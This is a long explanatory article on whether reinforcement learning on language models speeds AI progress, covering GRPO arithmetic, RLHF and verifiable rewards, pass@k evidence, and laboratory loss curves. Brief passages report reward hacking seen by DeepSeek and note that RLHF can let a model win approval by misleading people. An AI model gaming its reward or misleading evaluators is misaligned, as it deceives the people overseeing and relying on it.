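# Does reinforcement learning speed up AI progress, and what should safety researchers do about it?

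## What does reinforcement learning add to a model that has learned to imitate text?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. It became famous through games such as Go, and since 2022 it has also been a standard stage in building large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models first learn to imitate a vast amount of human text, then train on scores.

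AI safety researchers, who try to keep very capable AI systems from doing serious harm, disagree about what this second stage means for them. If reinforcement learning speeds up AI progress, they have less time to prepare for the results. Safety researchers also did some of the early work on applying reinforcement learning to language models, and people have long disagreed about whether that work sped up AI.

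### Imitation

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To write, it samples one, adds it to the text and repeats. Pretraining adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gives high probability to the token that actually came next in the training text. The quantity this process pushes down is the pretraining loss:

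loss = −(average of log p(actual next token, given the tokens before it))

This quantity is also called log-perplexity, and lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI reported values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for one of its recent models, which had begun producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If those are natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to the correct next token rose from roughly 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to roughly 47 per cent for the recent model. OpenAI measured this on its internal code, so the numbers don't apply to other laboratories' models.

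A base model is one that has only been pretrained, and it continues text. If it is given a question, it may well write three more, because lists of questions are common on the web. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) traced such failures to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions.

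The simplest fix is supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model trains on those answers with the same next-token objective as before. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts. The model is still imitating text, but the text is a smaller and better-chosen set. This is also true when a stronger AI model writes the answers. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) classes that method as imitation learning and notes that the student model has difficulty surpassing its teacher.

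### One training step, in numbers

In RL fine-tuning, the model learns from its own attempts instead of from demonstrations. The attempts are scored, and the model is updated to make the better ones more likely. When a program does the scoring, by comparing a maths result with the known answer or by running software tests, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

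A widely used algorithm for the update is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Suppose the model makes eight attempts at one competition problem and the checking program finds two of them correct. Correct attempts earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

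| | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each of the 2 correct attempts | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| Each of the 6 wrong attempts | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. The update then makes each token in the two correct attempts more likely in the context where it occurred, and each token in the six wrong attempts less likely.

A reinforcement learning step pushes less on tokens that already had a high probability. For a token with probability p, the push on the score behind that probability is proportional to the advantage times (1 − p). In a correct attempt, where the advantage is 1.73, a token with probability 0.99 gets a push of 1.73 × 0.01, or about 0.02. A token with probability 0.10 gets about 1.56, some ninety times as much. So the step barely affects the grammar and routine algebra that the model would have written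 anyway. It mostly affects the points where the attempts diverged, where one set up a substitution and another started guessing.

GRPO also limits changes to the model in two ways. It stops pushing a token's probability further once it has moved a set amount from its starting value (up by 28 per cent or down by 20 per cent with the settings Chen and colleagues used), and it penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model.

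This way of assigning credit is crude. A correct attempt may contain a mistake that the model later fixed, and that mistake gets the same +1.73 as the rest of the attempt. The method relies on a large number of attempts to average out such errors. An attempt's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with other attempts at the same prompt, which is why, as Nathan Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often sample far more attempts per prompt with GRPO than with older methods. DeepSeek trained the model R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts in total.

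By the same arithmetic, the model learns nothing from a problem when all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, because every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. A single success among eight gets an advantage of +2.65, so rare successes count for a lot, but there has to be at least one. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) reports this difficulty with Q, a terse programming language that is scarce in training data. The starting model solved none of the test problems, and ordinary GRPO got it to 5.0 per cent. With solved examples added to some of the early training prompts and gradually withdrawn, it reached 26.3 per cent.

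### Where the reward comes from

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key, and the first rewards for language models came from people's opinions. The technique is older than its use on chatbots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train systems on tasks where people can recognise a good performance but can't give one, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better clip. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices, on the assumption that

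P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards it assigns to the two clips. A lead of one point means that people should prefer that clip about 73 per cent of the time. The robot then trained against the reward model, which never gets tired, and about an hour of human feedback was enough for the backflip.

In March 2022 Ouyang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. They first used supervised fine-tuning to train the model on demonstrations. Labellers then ranked competing outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, they trained the language model against the reward model on 31,000 further prompts, without human labels. Labellers preferred the outputs of the resulting InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those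 of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. This comparison measures which answers people liked and includes the effect of the demonstrations, so it is weak evidence of new problem-solving ability. But it showed that a cheap final stage of training could matter more to users than a hundredfold difference in size. ChatGPT followed later in 2022, with the same methods and slightly different data collection.

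Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can reward a model for wrong answers, because the reward model is based on people's approval, and people can approve of mistakes. OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT (2022) attributed the model's confident errors partly to the lack of any "source of truth" during reinforcement learning. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the problems that no improvement within RLHF would fully fix, because people can be misled and a model can earn their approval by misleading them.

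Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) removes human opinion from the reward. Lambert and colleagues named the method in *Tulu 3* (2024), where they kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function. RLVR covers fewer tasks, since a program can check an integral or a sorting routine but not whether a condolence letter is any good.

Developers therefore use both kinds of reward. To train the finished R1 model, DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic, and reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness on general requests. It did not use neural reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had seen reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its designers did not intend. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that, for the same reason, the final stage of training used the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards only in the last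 400 of its 1,700 steps.

### Reasoning models and agents

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so if it has to answer at once, the answer gets only that much. A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, allows more computation because the model can write thousands of tokens of intermediate results and read them back as it goes. Computation done while a model is in use is called inference compute. Researchers had known since 2022 that a prompt as simple as "Let's think step by step" improved answers, but models at that time had learned to write out their reasoning mainly by imitating people.

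OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the reasoning of o1, released in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), accuracy rose smoothly both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent reasoning before answering. On AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, the earlier GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems, and o1 solved 74 per cent with a single attempt at each. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83 per cent, and using a learned scorer to pick from 1,000 attempts raised it to 93 per cent. The gap between 12 and 74 per cent reflects both o1's extra training and its far greater use of compute at inference.

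DeepSeek's R1-Zero, published in January 2025, is a cleaner case because it went straight from a base model to RLVR, with no demonstrations in between. Its score on the same exam rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. Although nobody rewarded length, its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, with more checking and more changes of approach. Part of the gain still came from inference compute. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, accuracy and length both jumped. The training seems to have largely taught the model how to use a longer chain of thought. Later models let the user choose how much reasoning to use. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), for example, describes a setting that trades accuracy against the compute used for reasoning.

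In 2025 and 2026 developers extended the method from single questions to agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a terminal or a web browser. An agent trains in an environment, which consists of a task, its setting and a scoring rule. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek had a model generate such tasks. The tasks were hard, and on a sample of 50 the model that generated them scored 12 per cent and the best competing model scored 62 per cent. Reinforcement learning on these synthetic tasks alone substantially improved a supervised fine-tuned model's scores on three separate agent benchmarks. This is some evidence that the skills transfer, at least to similar kinds of tool use.

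Building environments has since become a research subject of its own. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) rewrites existing tasks so that their difficulty suits the model in training, including making easier versions of tasks that are beyond it. Difficulty matters because when all eight attempts in a group fail, their advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from them.

### Beyond the people who wrote the data

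A model trained to imitate text would, at the lowest possible loss, write just as people wrote its training data, mistakes included. It could still know more than any one of those people, since no single writer knows everything in the data. But the imitation objective doesn't favour a proof that is better than the ones people wrote down. Reinforcement learning adds a reward for results, which favours such a proof if the model happens to write it and the checker accepts it.

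The standard example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules and no human games. It began with random moves, played against itself, and learned from the result of each game, scored +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In chess it overtook Stockfish, then a world-champion program, after four hours of training, and the fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish.

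In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (October 2017), which introduced AlphaZero's predecessor, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained two networks of the same design, one to predict human experts' moves and one by self-play. The first was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the second beat it within a day of training, which is direct evidence that imitation has a ceiling. The self-taught program also relied heavily on search, the computation it used to look ahead during play. Its final network was rated 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it on the Elo scale used for chess players, where a 200-point lead already means winning about three games in four.

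The analogy with board games may fail for language models. The rules of a board game score every game exactly, and self-play always provides an opponent of equal strength. Many language tasks, however, have no exact score, and a model that never succeeds at a task learns nothing from it.

There are, however, small examples of language models outperforming their teachers. *Orchard* (2026) reports that a browser agent with 4 billion parameters, trained on only 2,600 tasks, substantially outperformed its teacher, which had 235 billion. We wouldn't expect that from imitation alone. But the teacher was another model, and outperforming it on browser tasks is a much weaker result than outperforming the best people in a field.

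RLHF also raises the limit on a model's ability from what people can write to what they can judge. That was a large gain for the backflip, but it is a smaller one for a long technical argument, which may be nearly as hard to judge as to write.

None of this settles how much a language model gains from reinforcement learning in practice, and two companies with firsthand experience of such training describe it quite differently. In one post, OpenAI describes pretraining as the source of a model's intelligence, and reinforcement learning as one of several ways to elicit abilities already latent in it. It also concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't change perplexity but still brings a "drastic increase in capabilities". DeepSeek, by contrast, describes new reasoning strategies emerging in R1-Zero during the reinforcement learning itself.

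### An argument in four steps

The case for treating reinforcement learning as an accelerant, and for asking safety researchers to act on that, rests on four premises.

1. Reinforcement learning already gives language models abilities beyond those they get from imitation. The rival view is that it mostly makes reliable what the base model could already do occasionally, which researchers test with pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves.
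2. Developers can push it much further. Someone who grants the first premise can still expect the returns to shrink as the computing bill grows, or expect laboratories to run out of tasks that a program can check.
3. It has therefore brought forward the expected arrival of very capable AI. The "therefore" carries a good deal of weight here, because the same money and talent might otherwise have gone into pretraining and produced similar systems at a similar date.
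4. Safety researchers should count that speed-up when they choose their work. How much it should count depends on how soon somebody else would have done the same work, and on what the work does for safety.

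## Does reinforcement learning teach a model anything its base model could not do?

A model that goes from 10 to 25 per cent on a maths test after reinforcement learning may have learned new mathematics, or it may have become more consistent at mathematics it could already do sometimes. The higher score alone doesn't show which happened, so researchers give the base model and the trained model many attempts at each problem and see whether the base model catches up.

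### Many attempts at one problem

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k sampled attempts solves. Drawing exactly k attempts and looking for a success gives a noisy result. Researchers therefore draw a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and work out the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n would include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

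C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, so the fraction is the chance that all k picks are wrong. If 2 of 16 attempts are correct, pass@4 for that problem is 1 − 1,001/1,820, or 45 per cent. A test's score is the average over its problems.

The number of attempts allowed per problem, k, can affect which of two models looks better. Suppose a base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving any problem on a test at each attempt, while a trained model has a 90 per cent chance at each attempt on six problems in ten and no chance on the other four.

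| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 4 | 19% | 60% |
| 16 | 56% | 60% |
| 64 | 96% | 60% |

The trained model is the better choice for a single answer, but the base model overtakes it at about 18 attempts. The trained model can no longer solve four in ten of the problems that the base model solves when given enough attempts. Results like this are the main evidence that reinforcement learning only elicits abilities latent in the base model.

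### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for crossings in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained with RLVR. The six tests ranged from school word problems to AIME 2024, and the largest k was 128 or 1,024, depending on the test.

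The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems that includes a lot of physics, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the base model eventually overtook a trained model that had started nearly 30 points ahead. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

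The pattern was the same for programming, where lucky guesses are very unlikely because a solution has to pass all its unit tests, and for a model that reasons about pictures. Yue and colleagues also measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's answers on two AIME problems. Those answers looked like ones the base model already tends to write.

Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every k. So the test can detect new ability, which in this case came from imitation.

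The trained models' losses at large k are much smaller than their gains at k = 1. Yue and colleagues also ran GRPO themselves on a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on competition problems that it hadn't trained on:

| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss came later. In a comparison of six reinforcement learning algorithms, three produced models that scored slightly above the base model at k = 256 on these problems, and all six did on MATH500, an easier test. The evidence that reinforcement learning adds little at large k is therefore stronger than the evidence that it always lowers performance there.

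Small tests also make crossings hard to interpret. AIME has 30 problems a year, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a handbook based on runs with one or a few GPUs, describes a ranking from 36 test samples that changed when the test grew to 500. Verma still sides with the sceptics and titles one chapter "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand".

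### Reweighting

There is a theoretical reason to expect this. With a penalty for drift away from the starting model, RL fine-tuning maximises

expected reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ base model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's distribution over answers has moved from the base model's, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible solution has a simple form, which Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, credit to Korbak and colleagues (2022):

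probability after training = (base probability × exp(reward/β)) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the base model gives an answer zero probability, that answer still has zero probability afterwards. The new probability of any other answer is its base probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward.

If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). With β = 0.1 that factor is about 22,000, so if the base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the trained model solves it about 96 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning can therefore hugely change what a model does even if it only reweights the base model's answers.

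The formula also doesn't predict the fall in pass@k. Under it, training raises the success rate on every problem where that rate is above zero, so pass@k should rise for every k. The losses must come from how training works in practice. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible cause. In its mathematical model of GRPO, when a problem has several correct approaches, the one that was most probable at the start crowds out the others. A model that has dropped its less common approaches may fail on problems that need them.

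### The exploration limit

In practice a model learns nothing from a GRPO group in which every attempt fails. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the chance that a group of 16 contains a success is

1 − 0.999¹⁶ ≈ 1.6%

so it takes about 63 groups to get one. At one success in a million attempts it takes 62,500 groups. Even the roughly 5.3 million attempts of R1-Zero's entire training would have yielded only about five successes on such a problem.

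Even with unlimited sampling, a model that rarely succeeds at a task improves slowly. Rad and colleagues derive a formula for the case of a perfect checker. It implies that a model with a starting success rate of one in a thousand takes about 12 times as long to reach 50 per cent as a model starting at one in ten, and that a model starting at zero never reaches it.

These calculations treat each problem separately, which is the weak point of the argument. A language model uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on a problem it can sometimes solve also changes its answers to problems it can't. Whether this is enough to get past the exploration limit is an empirical question.

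### Getting the gain without the training

If reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model, better sampling from the base model should give the same result. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tested this with power sampling. They raised the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power, so an answer twice as likely as another became 16 times as likely.

This differs from lowering the "temperature", a standard setting that sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose only one answer starts with token A, with a probability of 0.40, and two answers start with token B, with a probability of 0.25 each. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers favours A (0.16 against a combined 0.125 for B). Squaring the probabilities of the tokens themselves favours B (0.25 against 0.16), even though the most likely answer starts with A.

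Nobody can calculate the sharpened distribution directly, because that would mean summing over all possible answers. Karan and Du's program approximates it by repeatedly rewriting an answer from a random point onwards and deciding whether to keep the new version, mostly on the basis of how probable the base model finds it. This costs about nine times as many tokens as writing one answer. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B the scores were:

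| | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| After GRPO on maths problems | 78.5% | 53.7% |

Power sampling comes close to GRPO on mathematics and beats it on programming, which wasn't part of the GRPO training. Lowering the temperature alone takes no extra compute and gets two-thirds of GRPO's gain on MATH500. Comparing GRPO with ordinary sampling from the base model therefore exaggerates what reinforcement learning adds.

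The result doesn't hold on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried power sampling on Qwen3-4B-Base with 120 AIME problems and a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer. GRPO had raised this model's pass@1 from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. Power sampling did no better than always taking the most likely token, and it often left answers unfinished or stuck in repetition. On MATH-500, power sampling gained about 2 points, compared with 13 for GRPO.

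Zhang and colleagues then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token. They disagreed at about 4 per cent of positions, and these substitutions recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain. The trained model began its answers with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with that word alone recovered 35 per cent of the gain. That part of the gain looks like elicitation. The trained model's later choices contributed more, though, and using the base model's own most likely token at the same positions recovered only a small part of their benefit.

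This experiment supports both sides. The base model can evidently carry out nearly all the steps of a correct solution, as the sceptics claim. But it can't reliably choose the right next step at a small number of points in the solution, and giving more weight to the choices it already favours doesn't fix this. The mixture of the two models also solved 67.5 per cent of the problems within 256 attempts, against 61.4 per cent for the trained model alone. So most of the accuracy gain is possible without narrowing the range of problems the model can solve given many attempts.

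Experiments with odd rewards also support the sceptics. Talwar and colleagues cite work by Shao and colleagues in which mathematical reasoning improved even when the reward was barely related to correctness, or negatively correlated with it. They also cite an experiment in which training on a single problem produced most of the gain that usually takes thousands. A reward that carries no information about which answers are right can't teach a model new mathematics, so such gains must come from something the model already had.

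But this doesn't happen everywhere. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks and deliberately corrupted the checker. Accuracy rose only when the checker accepted correct programs more often than wrong ones, and it fell when the reverse was true.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Another reply is that pass@k overstates the ability of base models. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have about a 64 per cent chance of producing the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. A high score at k = 1,024 may therefore be weak evidence of reasoning.

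In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the final answer and the chain of thought are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR. They had a separate 8-billion-parameter language model judge each chain of thought several times, and checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand.

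The base model caught up with the trained model on the ordinary measure, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed ahead on the stricter measure at every K up to 1,024 on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The 2025 problems are the better evidence because they were released after the base model's training data ended. The gap was smaller on two easier tests, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

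Wen and colleagues also give a reason why rewarding only the final answer should improve the reasoning. If correct reasoning leads to a correct answer more often than faulty reasoning does, then attempts with correct reasoning have a positive advantage on average, and those with faulty reasoning have a negative one. The argument fails where a wrong shortcut reliably gives the right answer, which they acknowledge can happen.

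Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read solutions by hand. They found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest school-level problems that the base model solved, and for 5 of 6 AIME problems. The samples are small and come from a smaller model than the one Wen and colleagues tested. The stricter measure relies on an AI judge whose errors are hard to estimate. If the judge is slightly too lenient, then over a thousand attempts it will accept at least one solution to almost any problem, even when the reasoning is invalid. It will also favour the trained model if it gives higher marks to a thorough style.

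Lucky guesses probably explain part of the catch-up on AIME. They don't explain it in programming.

### Training for longer

Most of the RL-trained models in these comparisons had fairly short training runs on one subject. NVIDIA researchers used a method called ProRL to test whether longer and more varied training does better. NVIDIA's report *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on some 136,000 tasks in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following.

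The penalty for moving away from the starting model was tiny (β = 0.0001). The researchers also periodically replaced the reference copy in the penalty with a recent version of the model, so the penalty no longer tied the model to where it had started. With these settings, the reweighting formula barely restrains the model, and the exploration limit is the one that matters. Pass@1 rose over the starting model by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. The starting model wasn't strictly a base model, because it had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

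The ProRL paper claimed that some of the resulting solutions were out of the starting model's reach even with extensive sampling. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, a group that includes four of ProRL's own authors, checked this question by question, with up to 8,192 attempts per problem in mathematics and up to 16,384 on some puzzles. For the later of two ProRL models, the result was:

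| | Questions |
| --- | --- |
| Both models solved it at least once | 2,388 |
| Only the ProRL model solved it | 48 |
| Only the starting model solved it | 175 |
| Neither solved it | 793 |

If the same model were tested twice, some questions would switch between solved and unsolved by chance, but about as many in each direction. The excess of losses is therefore real, and it is some evidence against the claim that long training expands what a model can do. The losses were much smaller in the larger models that Wu and colleagues tested. One with 14 billion parameters lost 23 questions and gained 8, out of more than 2,400 that it could solve. The larger models were also trained differently, so size may not be the reason.

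Results varied widely between individual puzzles, which the totals don't show. On a hard graph-colouring task, the first ProRL model was right 96 per cent of the time with one attempt and the starting model 12 per cent, but both reached 100 per cent within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, the ProRL model scored 28 per cent and the starting model 4 per cent with one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts the ProRL model scored 30 per cent and the starting model 40 per cent. On three other puzzles, the ProRL model kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tested. Long training seems to add something on a few tasks but lose rare successes on others.

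Wu and colleagues also trained one base model separately with reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, using the same dataset. On Minerva, reinforcement learning scored 41 per cent with one attempt, compared with 36 per cent for supervised fine-tuning. With 256 attempts, it scored 55 per cent, compared with 67 per cent. This agrees with what Yue and colleagues found about distillation. Good demonstrations widen the range of problems that a model can solve, and reinforcement learning makes the model more reliable within that range.

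### Building new skills from old ones

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model something new comes from tasks that require combining skills the model already has. Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model simple operations on strings of letters, then trained it with reinforcement learning on nested combinations of those operations. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used the same kind of task and found that reinforcement learning substantially improved accuracy on combinations the model hadn't seen.

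*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The researchers removed the calculation pattern A/B + C, and every longer pattern built on it, from the training puzzles. The base model could write the pattern but very rarely did so on puzzles where it was the right one, even with 512 times the training budget. The model learned to use the pattern through reinforcement learning on the remaining puzzles.

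*Composition-RL* (2026) found a similar result for ordinary mathematics in larger models. It joined pairs of problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. Training on these pairs raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three problems to 69 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for reinforcement learning on single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78 and 58 per cent. These are average scores over eight attempts, so they don't rule out that the base model could have solved the same chains with enough tries.

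In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model from scratch on an artificial language, which removed most of the doubt about what the base model had seen. The language has 20 symbols and rules that each replace a string with a single symbol, or a single symbol with a string. During pretraining, the model saw random chains of single steps. In reinforcement learning, it had to reduce a long string to one symbol, and it earned a reward of 1 only if that symbol was correct.

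Answers were limited to 256 tokens, which was too short to solve the harder problems by applying one rule at a time. The model could solve them only by finding shortcuts that combined rules into a single step. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model can go from "bae" straight to "a". No such combined steps had appeared in pretraining.

With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 10 of 16 problems at the first level of difficulty, 3 at the second, 1 at the third and none at the fourth or fifth. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at the fourth and fifth levels within 16 attempts, although its training had included no problems above the third level. The researchers could check every step against the rules, and they saw valid shortcuts appear, spread and then recur across problems.

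This shows how a model can get past the exploration limit. Sixty per cent of the training problems were at the first level, where the base model sometimes succeeded. Learning from those problems let it sometimes solve problems at the next level, and so on. A calculation that treats the hardest problem in isolation leaves out these intermediate steps.

The learning also depended on failed attempts. A comparison copy of the model, trained to imitate its own successful attempts, improved faster at first but then stalled. A successful attempt can contain an invalid step that happened to do no harm, and imitation copies that step too. GRPO compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it makes steps that are more common in the failures less likely.

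Then they repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. They gave the operations meaningless names and used demonstrations to teach the model only single steps. The starting model rarely solved the harder circuits in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 57 of 160 in 16 attempts. It also correctly used a shortcut on 7 of the 9 circuits where the shortcut applied, although neither the demonstrations nor the reinforcement learning problems had required it.

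There are two reasons for caution. First, the problems are difficult because of an artificial limit on length. With more room, the starting model could presumably have solved them one step at a time, and reinforcement learning produced a shorter method. Second, zero successes in 1,024 attempts at one problem is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3 per cent.

The earlier training data also has to contain the right patterns. When Abdulsalam and colleagues used pretraining data in which one shrinking step seldom followed another, the shortcuts never reliably appeared, even if the data contained just as many shrinking steps overall. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports something similar for chained arithmetic problems. Reinforcement learning extended the model's ability from two-part problems to chains of three to five parts, but apparently only if the earlier fine-tuning had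 included some two-part examples.

Such experiments use models with at most a few tens of billions of parameters and modest amounts of training, so they may be weak evidence about the much longer training runs at leading laboratories.

### What "already in the base model" means

A language model gives every possible next token a probability above zero. As Wu and colleagues point out, this means that every finite text has some probability under the base model, including a correct proof of every provable theorem. The same is true of a model with random parameters. Taken literally, then, the claim that reinforcement learning adds nothing new is true of any kind of training. Yue and colleagues accept this, and their argument relies on their base models having succeeded within realistic numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024.

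A claim about what a base model can't do therefore needs to say how many attempts the model gets, and a sensible number depends on whether anyone can recognise a correct answer. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct, even if nobody could pick it out. Suppose that one attempt in a million is correct and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, a million attempts cost $10,000. That may be worth paying for an important proof that a computer can check. If a person has to read the attempts at one minute each, checking them takes about eight years of full-time work, so in practice the base model can't solve the problem.

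An ability can be new in two senses. It is new in principle if the base model lacked even the ingredients for it, so that nothing in the model favoured the right answer over nonsense. None of the experiments above shows reinforcement learning creating an ability of that kind, and the pretraining results suggest that it usually can't. An ability is newly usable if the base model had the ingredients but getting the right answer out of it would have been impractical. The shortcut experiments come close to showing that reinforcement learning can create this second kind of ability, which matters more for the pace of AI progress.

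Reliability on small steps can also turn into new ability on long tasks. Suppose a task requires ten correct steps in a row, and each model's chance of getting a step right equals its graph-colouring score, 12 per cent for the starting model and 96 per cent for the trained one. The trained model would complete the task about 66 per cent of the time, and the starting model about once in 1.6 billion attempts. If a program checked each step, the starting model could retry only the steps it got wrong, and it would finish the task after about 83 attempts at single steps.

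## How much of recent progress at the leading laboratories came from reinforcement learning?

Most of the experiments described so far used small models and short training runs. The leading laboratories train much larger models, keep most of the details secret and change several things between models. Until late 2026, outsiders had little basis for estimating how much progress came from reinforcement learning rather than pretraining.

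In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with a loss curve for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). They were debating whether laboratories should use the loss to limit AI development, but their figures are also evidence about where progress came from. Reinforcement learning happens after pretraining, so it can't change the loss of the base model. If two models have equally good base models but one is much more capable, its extra ability must have come from something other than the base model.

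### What the curves measure

OpenAI calculates the loss on a fixed sample of its internal code that it keeps out of the training data. The loss uses natural logarithms, as Sebastian Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), so a loss of 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.904, or about 40.5 per cent.

Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor. A model that predicts text better can also compress it further, because a compression program needs about −log₂(p) bits to store a token to which the model gave probability p. A loss of 0.904 works out to an average of about 1.30 bits per token. Pachocki reports a loss of 0.76 for a recent base model, which works out to about 1.10. If both models split the code into the same tokens, the one with the lower loss would compress it into a file about 16 per cent smaller.

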